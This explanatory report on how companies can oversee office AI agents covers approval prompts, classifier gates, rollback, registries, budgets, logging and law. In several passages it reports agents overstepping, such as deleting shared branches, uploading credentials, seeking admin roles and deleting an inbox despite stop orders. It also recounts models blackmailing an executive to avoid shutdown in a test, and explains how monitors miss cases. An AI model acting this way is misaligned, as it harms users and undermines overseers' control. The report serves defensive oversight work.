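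On the Team plan, publishing usually defaults to "Open". On the Enterprise plan, Anthropic sets it to "Open" if security scanning is on, and scanning is on by default where it is available. An Enterprise customer that never looks at these settings may therefore have no human review of published skills. The scan checks for malicious content, so it would not catch the incorrect forecasting rule. Companies with certain privacy configurations, including the one for US health data, cannot use the scan.

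Requiring review also takes time. Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill when they labelled their sample by hand, and they were judging only security. At that rate, reviewing 30 skills a week would take 7.5 to 15 hours, not counting the time finance needs to check a forecasting rule. If the queue grows too long, employees can share skills directly with colleagues without review. Even if the company turns off direct sharing, they can still paste the instructions into a message.

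It is easier to start with strict publishing rules and relax them later. Skills published before a change from "Open" to "Requires review" stay in the library, so someone has to go back and check them.

A sensible compromise is to let employees build skills for themselves and share them within a small team, but require review before a skill reaches the whole company. Skills that run scripts or change a system of record deserve review even within a team. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement at an imaginary finance company, Pluto, where most groups share skills freely among themselves but the payments group must approve a skill before anyone shares it. Pluto enforces the payments rule mainly through its own policy and a named reviewer, because the publishing setting covers only what goes into the organisation's library.

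## Can employees supervise agents that act in their name?

Colleagues can review a skill before anyone uses it, but once an agent is working, the employee who gave it the task is often the last check. She can approve its actions one at a time or judge the finished work. Experiments in 2026 found that people are poor at reviewing individual actions. There is less evidence about how well they judge finished work.

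### What an approval rate leaves out

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Researchers call this "approval fatigue". By August 2026, the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

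A careful supervisor can have a high approval rate, because most requests are harmless and people should approve them. Suppose five requests in 1,000 are harmful. A supervisor who refuses only those five approves 99.5% of requests. Another who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all five harmful ones has a lower approval rate, 97%, despite missing every harmful request.

Some of Anthropic's other figures suggest that people click without reading. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests, and 62% have at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so these figures don't show how much harm people prevent either. To measure that, someone has to mix harmful requests in with the others and count how many people refuse them.

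### How many harmful requests people catch

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's classifier, which reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

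Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison turned out. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the announcement's prompt injection results, and the study of testers needs it just as much.

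Two smaller studies used tasks closer to office work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing.

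| Study | Who reviewed the requests | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers on office tasks | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

People missed bad requests most often where those requests were rarest. Rarity may not be the only reason, because the studies differ in other ways too. For example, a shell command is harder to read than "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". But Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and violations in a real office are probably much rarer than one in two. The two office studies may therefore make employees look more vigilant than they would be after a month of harmless prompts.

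Yan's figure is skewed in the opposite direction by an action many travellers would welcome. Of the 34 people, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, more than approved any other unrequested action. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%, though that still includes 12 people who let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

Employees may not notice that they are supervising badly. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three permission systems tested, including the one that stopped the least. Employees may also miss attacks. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that someone had compromised the agent helping them.

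### Showing the reviewer more

An approval prompt usually describes only the next action, which can look harmless on its own. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

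The researchers tested four versions of the prompt. The last one quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, with links to the evidence.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
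| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The benefit of organising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the organised version cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Neither version did better when the violation depended on a chain of several files.

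Better prompts also take longer to read. An employee who reviews 40 requests a day would spend about 11 minutes on the short prompts and 22 on the best ones. With the best ones, she would also refuse slightly more legitimate work. Even with the best prompt, reviewers who knew they were there to judge requests approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones.

### Asking less often

A company can save the employee's attention for actions that are hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders each need an explicit rule, though not necessarily the same one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asked the user for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive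 sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Watching an agent live has its own drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how well people coped with manipulative web pages when they did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. An employee who has to watch her agent read email also saves much less time.

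Asking people to approve fewer actions may not make them more careful with the ones they still review. In one of Yan's three groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than people who were asked about every action.

Yan's third group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the prompts appeared, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. The share of those actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action.

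Yan can't explain why. The rules may have been too broad, since "never spend money" would also have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride the user wanted. But 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for reading private data, even though every such action in the simulation was unnecessary. In a company, an administrator who knows the job could write narrower rules, such as allowing email to existing customers but holding messages to new addresses.

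### Letting a model decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode decides whether an action may go ahead:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and edits within the project folder.
2. For everything else, a fast model gives a one-word verdict and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If it objects, the model looks at the same material again and reasons at length before deciding.
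4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a misleading explanation cannot cause it to make a bad decision.

The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 such actions a day would meet about one false block a day. The process also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode from outside the company, and Yan reports that auto mode missed some oversteps when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

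In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Office requests are often just as vague. "Tidy up the customer list" could mean correcting the spelling of names or deleting the records of 300 customers who haven't bought anything this year.

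Even a good classifier lets some harmful actions through at the scale of a company. If 1,000 employees each have an agent that takes 40 consequential actions a day, and one action in 1,000 is harmful, the agents take 40 harmful actions a day. At the rates in Anthropic's study of testers, people answering approval prompts would miss about 35 of them, and auto mode would miss about four.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many office workers will get it without choosing it. The study of dangerous commands covers only Claude Code, so it does not measure how often the classifier would stop an agent from changing the wrong customer's contract.

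### Previews and ways to undo

People and classifiers usually judge an action by its description, but the same action can have different effects depending on where it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer's command for clearing temporary files, which deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the agent's command there and sends a second model a report of what changed. If that model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. The researchers tested Caper on tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching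 tasks in which the tool was harmless. However, the researchers were testing their own design, and each system attempted each task only once.

Office software could show employees similar previews. The finance manager whose agent misread a column might have noticed the mistake if a screen had shown that 200 suppliers were about to move from 60-day to 16-day payment terms. A preview like this is easier to judge than the code that produces it.

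An action can be fully undone only while its effects stay within systems the company controls. Caper disables the network because a rollback cannot bring back data that has left the sandbox. In an office, the company can restore an old version of a spreadsheet, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. A change to payment terms is only partly reversible, because the manager can restore the old terms in seconds but can't undo early payments already made to suppliers. A short delay before an action takes effect can help in such cases, and Yan suggests a countdown during which the user can cancel.

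### Runs that nobody is watching

A scheduled agent may need a decision at 3 a.m., when nobody is available to make it. If Claude Code is running without a screen where it can ask the user, auto mode ends the process once the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions. This is safe, but the employee may arrive to find the task unfinished.

A company can also limit how much each run may change. If an agent normally updates about 15 customer records a night, a limit of 50 would stop a run that was about to update 600, even if all 600 needed updating. The limit would not detect 15 wrong updates every night, so someone still needs to check a sample of the records in the morning.

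### Judging the finished work

An employee who cannot judge each step may still be able to judge the result. A tax accountant can check a memo on sales tax because she knows the rules and can look up the sources. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and calls for supervision while the agent is working. That is hard to do, given the studies of approval prompts, so a company will probably need some supervision during the work and some review of the results.

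Experts also miss errors that they could easily find. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of the fee for a report that cited nonexistent publications. Deloitte had used generative AI in the work, and an academic outside the firm spotted the errors. A search for each title would have exposed them. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that people may fail to check even when their professional reputation is at stake.

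Larger tasks are harder to check. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards and reduced the need to watch it live. Developers can also run automated tests and see which lines changed. A sales director who asks for "a dashboard of revenue by region" gets a large piece of work all at once, most of it code she can't read.

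Suppose her company has 400 customers who each pay $50,000 a year, for a total of $20 million. The agent's program matches customers to contracts, and 20 customers have two contracts because they renewed early. The program counts their revenue twice, so the dashboard shows $21 million. The charts look professional, and a 5% error is too small to seem absurd.

She could catch this without reading any code. Comparing the total with the finance department's figure would reveal the missing or extra million. She could also check the numbers by hand for five customers she knows well, including an unusual one, and ask the agent to list the rows behind one region's total, where duplicates would be visible. These checks take perhaps half an hour, but they test the dashboard only as it is today. If a new kind of contract appears in March, the program may start miscounting again.

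### Apps that employees build

An app carries a further risk if other people use it, because its builder may not know what can go wrong. In 2025, staff at the coding company Replit examined 1,645 apps built with Lovable, a rival service that turns descriptions into working software. They found that 170 of the apps, about one in ten, let outsiders read data about their users because the builders had not set the database's access rules correctly. The apps worked normally, so the builders had no reason to suspect a problem.

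That rate probably does not apply to apps inside a company workspace. The Lovable apps were on the public internet, whereas Cloudflare OS isolates each app and checks each user's permissions when the app fetches data. A salesperson who builds an app there and forgets about access rules is much less likely to expose customer records to strangers. But these protections don't detect an app that miscalculates a discount or breaks after someone renames a column.

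Cloudflare's rule that the human owns the output has to cover both the tax memo and the dashboard app. Rhea explains that people are responsible for defining the quality, testing and workflows that rely on what AI produces. This works well for the memo, because the accountant who must check it knows how to. The sales director must also check her dashboard, but she can judge only whether the totals are right, not whether the code will handle next year's contracts.

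Cloudflare's engineers have support that would help her. Agents review code changes, and each part of the code has an owner who is accountable for its quality. For other staff, Rhea describes controls on data access and a network of "champions", early adopters such as a sales leader in London, who help their colleagues use the platform. A champion in sales may well notice that a revenue figure is too high, but finding the double counting in the code takes a different skill.

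The rule is fairer if the company matches the amount of help to the number of people who depend on an app. An employee can reasonably own a private tracker for her laptop requests without help. Before an app sets prices or calculates commissions, someone who can read its code should test it, including on cases with known answers. The same applies when a manager inherits an app from an employee who has left. He may not even know what the app is for unless its author wrote down its purpose, its data sources and a few expected results to test against.

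### When an agent does more than anyone asked

Agents sometimes overstep even when no attacker, faulty skill or bad instruction is involved. Anthropic distinguishes two common causes. In the first, an overeager agent pursues the right goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a password it found. In the second, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy.

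Anthropic's internal log describes an agent that deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to restructure a live database. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job might have belonged to someone else.

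More recent cases come from actions that auto mode blocked at Anthropic. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Both agents were trying to finish their work, and a person glancing at the prompt might have mistaken either action for progress.

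In the clearest example from everyday work, recounted by Yan, an AI safety director at Meta told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Few people are better prepared to supervise an agent, but her only controls were instructions that the model could fail to follow. A connector without permission to delete email would have prevented the loss, and so would a stop button that cut off the agent's access.

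None of these cases shows how often agents overstep. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate among ordinary sessions is presumably much lower, since these had already raised suspicion. Users also chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

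### From the laboratory to the office

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several developers managed email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

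Those models are now old. In its 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic writes that it does not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests every new model for this. This is the developer's own judgement, so a company that gives agents access to its mailboxes has reason to want it checked. But the logged cases of overeager agents are a better guide for planning everyday controls than the blackmail scenario, because they arose during real work.

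Some of those cases would be hard to repeat in an office workspace. An agent cannot go looking for other people's passwords if gatekeepers hold all the credentials, and a calendar connector gives it no way to shut down a computing cluster. Other cases could happen with very little access. An agent told to "cancel my meeting with Sam" can cancel a meeting with the wrong Sam, and an agent that fails to save a price list to the shared drive can email it to the customer instead.

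Narrow access can therefore prevent the worst accidents while leaving many ordinary ones, which are sometimes harder to undo in office systems than in code. Programmers keep a full history of their code, so they can usually restore a deleted branch from somebody's copy. A customer database may record only the latest value in each field, so if an agent overwrites a renewal date, the employee has to remember the old one or find the contract.

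## What must the company decide, record and answer for?

When an agent overwrites a renewal date by mistake, someone has to restore it, find out what went wrong and answer to the customer. This is much easier if the company has already decided who owns the agent, who can stop it and what to record. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, recommends turning on recording before employees get access, because nobody can fill gaps in the record later.

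### Which tasks and data to allow

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

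The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

| Risk | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker who takes over a minor tool it uses can approve payments. |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks from when it started, so an attacker can keep using an approval that should have lapsed. |
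| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. |
| Structural | One agent produces false information, and the agents that depend on it accept it as true. |
| Accountability | Several agents share the work of approving a payment, and their scattered logs don't reveal which one made the mistake. |

Many of the recommended controls limit access. Each agent should have its own identity, short-lived credentials and only the permissions its task requires, and a central service should check every request. Companies should give agents little autonomy at first and increase it gradually. People should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies also want agents to be unable to alter their own logs.

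Cloudflare and Ramp have gone much further than this advice allows. Their agents work with customer databases, call recordings and other internal systems. Many of the tasks that employees most want to hand over depend on such data. For example, an agent has to read a customer's contract to write a useful renewal brief.

The agencies are cautious mainly because the technology for securing agents is immature. They point out that current security tests can miss important problems and that agents may behave unexpectedly, so for now they put containment ahead of efficiency. Rhea argues that AI should free employees to spend more time with customers. A workspace with logs and filters is also safer than giving one employee the keys to about a dozen systems, which someone in sales had asked Rhea to do. But Cloudflare could have refused that request, and it now sells the products the workspace runs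 on.

The agencies write partly for defence and critical infrastructure, where a mistake could do far more damage than a bad sales brief. Their examples of failures are invented, and they do not say how often such failures happen. They do not define "low-risk", and some of their controls are for high-stakes actions that a company following their main advice would never let an agent take.

A company could treat the advice as its default and require a reason for each exception. The renewal brief is a reasonable exception, because the agent changes nothing and the salesperson reads the result. Letting an agent change suppliers' bank details is harder to justify, because one mistake can send money where the company can't recover it. The head of finance, who answers for the supplier records, should make that decision rather than the employee who built the agent.

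### Who owns each agent

The agencies recommend that the company keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent missing from it. A useful entry would name the agent's owner and purpose, the systems it can read or change, its schedule and budget, and the person who can stop it.

Compiling this list later can be tedious. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, each cloud run of a scheduled Cowork task appears as a separate session, with no field for the task's name or schedule. An agent that runs every weekday therefore produces about 22 sessions a month. An administrator can group them by the agent's ID but has to read them to learn what the agent is for.

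Surveys more often measure how hard companies find AI governance than how many have such a registry. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, by Cloudflare's Lu, Johnson and Kumar, cites a Stanford report in which 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge as their biggest obstacle to responsible AI governance. That figure doesn't show how many organisations keep a list of their agents.

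At Cloudflare, the people who deploy an agent own it, and a manager inherits the agents of anyone who leaves. Cloudflare's employees recently made about one app each per month. At that rate, someone who left after two years would leave about 24 apps. Many would be abandoned experiments, but the manager would have to find out which ones still matter.

The company can make this easier by acting before the employee's last day:

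1. She lists her agents, apps and schedules, and explains what each one is for. The company also saves her account ID. Anthropic's transcripts keep the ID after she leaves but no longer show her email address, so an investigator may need the company's own list to work out who she was.
2. Her manager pauses anything that contacts customers or changes records.
3. For each agent, he decides whether to keep it, give it to a colleague who uses it or delete it. He also checks whose permissions it will use from now on.
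4. IT closes her accounts and revokes any access she gave to agents.
5. IT collects her laptop. For local sessions, Cowork stores the conversation history there, and Anthropic says administrators cannot delete it centrally.

Her manager is a sensible default owner because he knows what the team does. But if she built a pricing app that only the finance team uses, someone in finance would be a better owner.

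### Who pays

Many companies began by giving all their engineers one shared key to a model. When a large bill arrived at the end of the month, the finance department could not tell who had run it up. Cloudflare (2026), in a June announcement of budgets for its model gateway, gives the possible example of an automated job that used 50 million tokens in a weekend.

The gateway sits between a company's software and the AI models it uses. An administrator can set a daily, weekly or monthly budget in dollars for a person, team, application or model. When a budget runs out, the gateway blocks further requests or sends them to a cheaper model. Budgets for individuals are reliable only if the gateway checks who is making each request, rather than accepting whatever name the application supplies.

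Blocking an agent that reaches its budget and switching it to a cheaper model both have risks. If the gateway blocks an agent that has updated 300 of 600 customer records, somebody has to work out where it stopped. A cheaper model can finish the job, but it may follow the company's skills less well or be easier to misdirect with a hostile email. Important jobs need their own budgets and need to be tested on the fallback model.

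Claude Cowork also lets administrators set budgets for groups. If an employee belongs to two groups, the lower budget applies, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide*.

Unusual spending can also be a sign that an agent has malfunctioned or that someone has stolen a login. Lu and colleagues describe a Cloudflare feature that compares each session's cost with the same account's sessions over the past 30 days. It raises an alert when two conditions hold:

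- The session costs more than twice the account's 95th percentile, the amount that only its most expensive 5% of sessions exceed.
- The session is among the most expensive 1% in the whole company. At Cloudflare, that means at least $200.

The second condition prevents alerts about trivial sums, but it also prevents alerts about some strange behaviour. To show why a company needs to compare an account with its own history, Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly spends $50. That session would not trigger an alert at Cloudflare's threshold of $200. An agent could also send a large payment to the wrong supplier while using only a few cents' worth of tokens, so a normal bill is weak evidence that agents are behaving properly.

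### Who can stop it

The employee who first notices a problem often can't switch the agent off. An owner of the company's Claude account can disable Cowork for everyone or, on the Enterprise plan, for particular groups. A separate switch controls cloud sessions. If only two people have owner rights and both are asleep when an accounts clerk sees an agent making wrong payments at 6 a.m., the clerk needs another way to stop it.

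Anthropic says new network rules apply only to new sessions, so changing the rules won't help with a session that is already running. A company should also test whether its main switch ends running sessions or only prevents new ones.

Cutting off access in the connected system is more dependable. The administrator of the payment system can disable the agent's login, which stops further payments even if the agent keeps trying. This works only if the system checks permission for every request. In the agencies' support-ticket example, the agent keeps relying on an old approval, so revoking access might have no immediate effect.

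The agencies recommend rehearsing the response to a compromised agent. A company could do this by starting a harmless test agent, asking someone outside IT to have it stopped, and timing how long that takes. At one payment every ten seconds, an agent that takes 40 minutes to stop could make 240 payments.

### What to record

To explain an agent's action, an investigator needs to know who asked for it, what the agent read, which skills it used, what it changed and who approved the change. No single log in the main products contains all of this.

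Cowork can send a live stream of events to a company's monitoring software. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, which announced an expanded version of this stream, lists tool calls, files read or changed, skills used, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. But according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions by default leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls, including file paths, and show skills the company wrote itself under a placeholder name. The company can include the prompt text and tool call details by turning on "content capture".

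Enterprise customers can also retrieve conversation transcripts through the Compliance API. The ordinary audit log records events such as sign-ins, file uploads and deleted conversations, but not their content.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork event stream | Tool calls, connected folders, approvals and approximate costs | By default, prompts, tool details and the names of the company's own skills | As long as the company keeps it |
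| Cowork transcripts | Prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of results | The model's reasoning and images | Six years by default for sessions on a laptop, with no default limit for cloud sessions |
| Claude audit log | Sign-ins, uploads and changes to accounts | What anyone asked or what the agent did | An export covers the past 180 days |
| Cloudflare model gateway | Prompts, replies, the provider, tokens and cost | Anything that happens without a call to a model | Depends on the customer's plan and start date |

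The transcripts and audit log require an Enterprise plan. A company on the cheaper Team plan has to rely mainly on the event stream to investigate an incident, so it should decide whether to capture content before one happens.

Cloudflare's gateway leaves a different gap in the record. When Rhea opens his help-desk report, the app fetches the data without calling a model, so the gateway records nothing. The gatekeeper that supplies the data has to keep its own record, which Cloudflare OS also uses to decide who may open the result.

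Cloudflare's *Logging* explains that a program can also keep a particular request out of the gateway's stored log by adding a header, a short instruction sent with the request. This can protect medical details, for example, but a faulty app, or one with a malicious author, could use it to hide what the app sent to the model. A separate export, which these headers do not affect, gives the company a second copy.

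Anthropic also now lets companies run their own endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensor, which looks for suspicious activity, inside Cowork's virtual machine on the laptop. This feature is in beta and does not cover cloud sessions.

### One wrong payment

Suppose a clerk uses Cowork on her laptop to pay a printing company. On 3 March, the agent sends $48,200 to the wrong bank account. The printer allows customers 60 days to pay, so nobody complains until 2 May. The table compares what happened with what Cowork's event stream would show by default.

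| Time | What happened | What the events show |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | The clerk asked the agent to pay the printer's latest invoice. | A prompt, without its text |
| 9:03 | The agent loaded the company's payment skill. | A skill with a placeholder name |
| 9:03 | The agent opened the invoice, a PDF in a connected folder. | A successful tool call and the folder's path |
| 9:05 | The agent changed the printer's bank details, with the clerk's approval. | A successful tool call that the user approved |
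| 9:06 | The agent sent the payment, with the clerk's approval. | Another successful tool call that the user approved |

The investigator starts with the payment system, which shows the time, the amount and the clerk's login. The agent used the clerk's access, so this record may not show whether the clerk or the agent made the payment. The investigator then looks for Cowork events from the same time. Each event includes an ID for the prompt that led to it, so the investigator can collect everything the agent did in response to that prompt.

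She now knows that an agent was involved and that the clerk approved two actions. Without content capture, though, she can't tell from the events that one of them changed a bank account. She needs the transcript, which contains the clerk's request and the account number the agent entered. There are still several possible explanations:

- **The clerk made a mistake.** She might have pasted the wrong account number into her request. The transcript would show this.
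- **Someone forged the invoice.** The transcript replaces the PDF with a note that its content is not shown, so the investigator needs the original file. If the clerk has deleted it and nobody kept the email it came with, she may never find out.
- **The skill was wrong.** It might have told the agent to update the bank details whenever an invoice had new ones. The skill's text can appear in the transcript, but Anthropic does not label it as a skill there. The investigator has to compare it with the version in the company's library on 3 March.
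- **The agent misread a genuine invoice.** The transcript omits the model's reasoning, so the investigator has to compare the invoice with the number the agent entered.

These explanations call for different remedies. A forged invoice would need to be reported to the police and the bank. A faulty skill may have affected other suppliers, so the company would have to check every payment that used it. If the investigator can't rule out either explanation, she has to treat both as possible.

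The clerk's approvals don't settle who was at fault, because people often approve requests without understanding them. If the prompt showed the old and new account numbers, she had a fair chance to catch the mistake. A second person who phoned the printer on a number already on file would have been more likely to catch it.

The transcript can also be incomplete. By default, the Compliance API returns only the first 10,000 bytes of what the agent sent to a tool. Suppose the agent had paid 200 suppliers in one batch and each payment took 90 bytes. The payment to the printer would be missing from the first response if it came after about the 111th payment. If the investigator noticed that the text had been cut off, she could request the rest, up to about a megabyte.

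Other gaps would leave the inquiry without a transcript. If the company had not enabled the Compliance API by 3 March, Anthropic would have no transcript of the laptop session to return. If the company deleted conversations after 30 days, the transcript would have been gone a month before the printer complained. And if an employee deletes a conversation along with its cloud session, the audit log can show that the conversation existed and when it was deleted, but not its contents.

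### How long records last

A company should base how long it keeps records on how long mistakes take to surface, as the 60-day invoice shows. A supplier may notice a missing payment within two months, while an error in a commission formula might go unnoticed until the annual audit.

Vendors' retention periods can be much shorter. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days, according to its June 2026 help page, so customers who want them for longer must download them continuously.

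Cloudflare's rules for storing logs depend on when a customer created its first gateway. According to Cloudflare's *Limits*, in June paying customers could store 10 million logs per gateway, after which Cloudflare stopped saving new ones. A company that made 2 million requests a month would reach this limit in five months, and its newest requests would then not be logged unless someone freed up space. Customers who created their first gateway on or after 24 September follow the rules for another product, Workers Logs. According to a preview of Cloudflare's *Workers Logs*, in April that product kept logs for at most seven days. These customers should check the current limit and export any logs they need to keep longer.

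When an administrator shortens the period for which Claude keeps conversations, the change applies to the whole organisation. In Anthropic's example of an imaginary finance company, Pluto, the payments group needs a short period, so everyone else has to accept it too. A reviewer copies anything Pluto must keep into a separate archive before it is deleted.

A company can also keep different records for different periods. It might keep a record of every change to suppliers' bank details for years, with the old value, the new value and the agent session ID, but delete most conversations after six months. This would preserve the facts about payments without storing every question employees have asked an agent.

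### Where the law applies

Data protection law applies whenever an agent handles information about identifiable people, which includes most emails, calendars and customer records. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using such data, should use no more than its purpose requires, and may not keep it longer than necessary. The company remains responsible when a vendor processes the data for it.

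If an agent emails customer records to the wrong person, the company generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It also has to describe what happened, and if it can't tell which records the agent read, it may have to assume the breach was larger than it was.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as a dismissal. If a manager only clicks "approve" on an agent's list of people to dismiss, that probably doesn't count as a human decision. The manager needs the authority and information to disagree, and has to consider each case.

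The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems intended for hiring, promoting or dismissing people, for assigning work based on their behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring or evaluating their performance. Article 26 requires employers that use such systems to do the following, among other things:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
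- give responsibility for oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An employer that relies on a vendor's 30-day log would have to start exporting its records by then.

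Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the much heavier duties of a provider. A general agent workspace doesn't become high-risk merely because employees use it, but a sales manager could change its purpose in an afternoon by building an agent that ranks his team for promotion based on their call notes. If the company registers every new agent, someone can check for high-risk purposes before anyone uses the agent.

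Some countries give workers more say than the AI Act does. In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council to represent them must get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A workspace that records every prompt under an employee's name would normally require this agreement, even if the company bought it for another reason.

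California civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related data for at least four years. A company with staff in both California and Europe may therefore have to keep some hiring records for years while showing that it does not keep other personal data too long.

### What the company learns about its employees

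The records that help explain a wrong payment also show how the clerk works. Anthropic's default retention period for laptop sessions is six years. An employee who writes 20 prompts a day, 220 days a year, will leave about 26,000 prompts in that time. These may include questions she would have been embarrassed to ask her manager, drafts she decided not to send and complaints about colleagues.

Even the limited event stream contains some private information. Cowork includes the employee's email address and the paths of connected folders, whatever the content capture setting. If an employee uses Cowork with a folder called "Appeal against my warning", the people who run the monitoring software can see the folder's name. Anthropic suggests filtering out paths that could be sensitive. Transcripts reveal much more, and Anthropic does not mask personal data or passwords in them.

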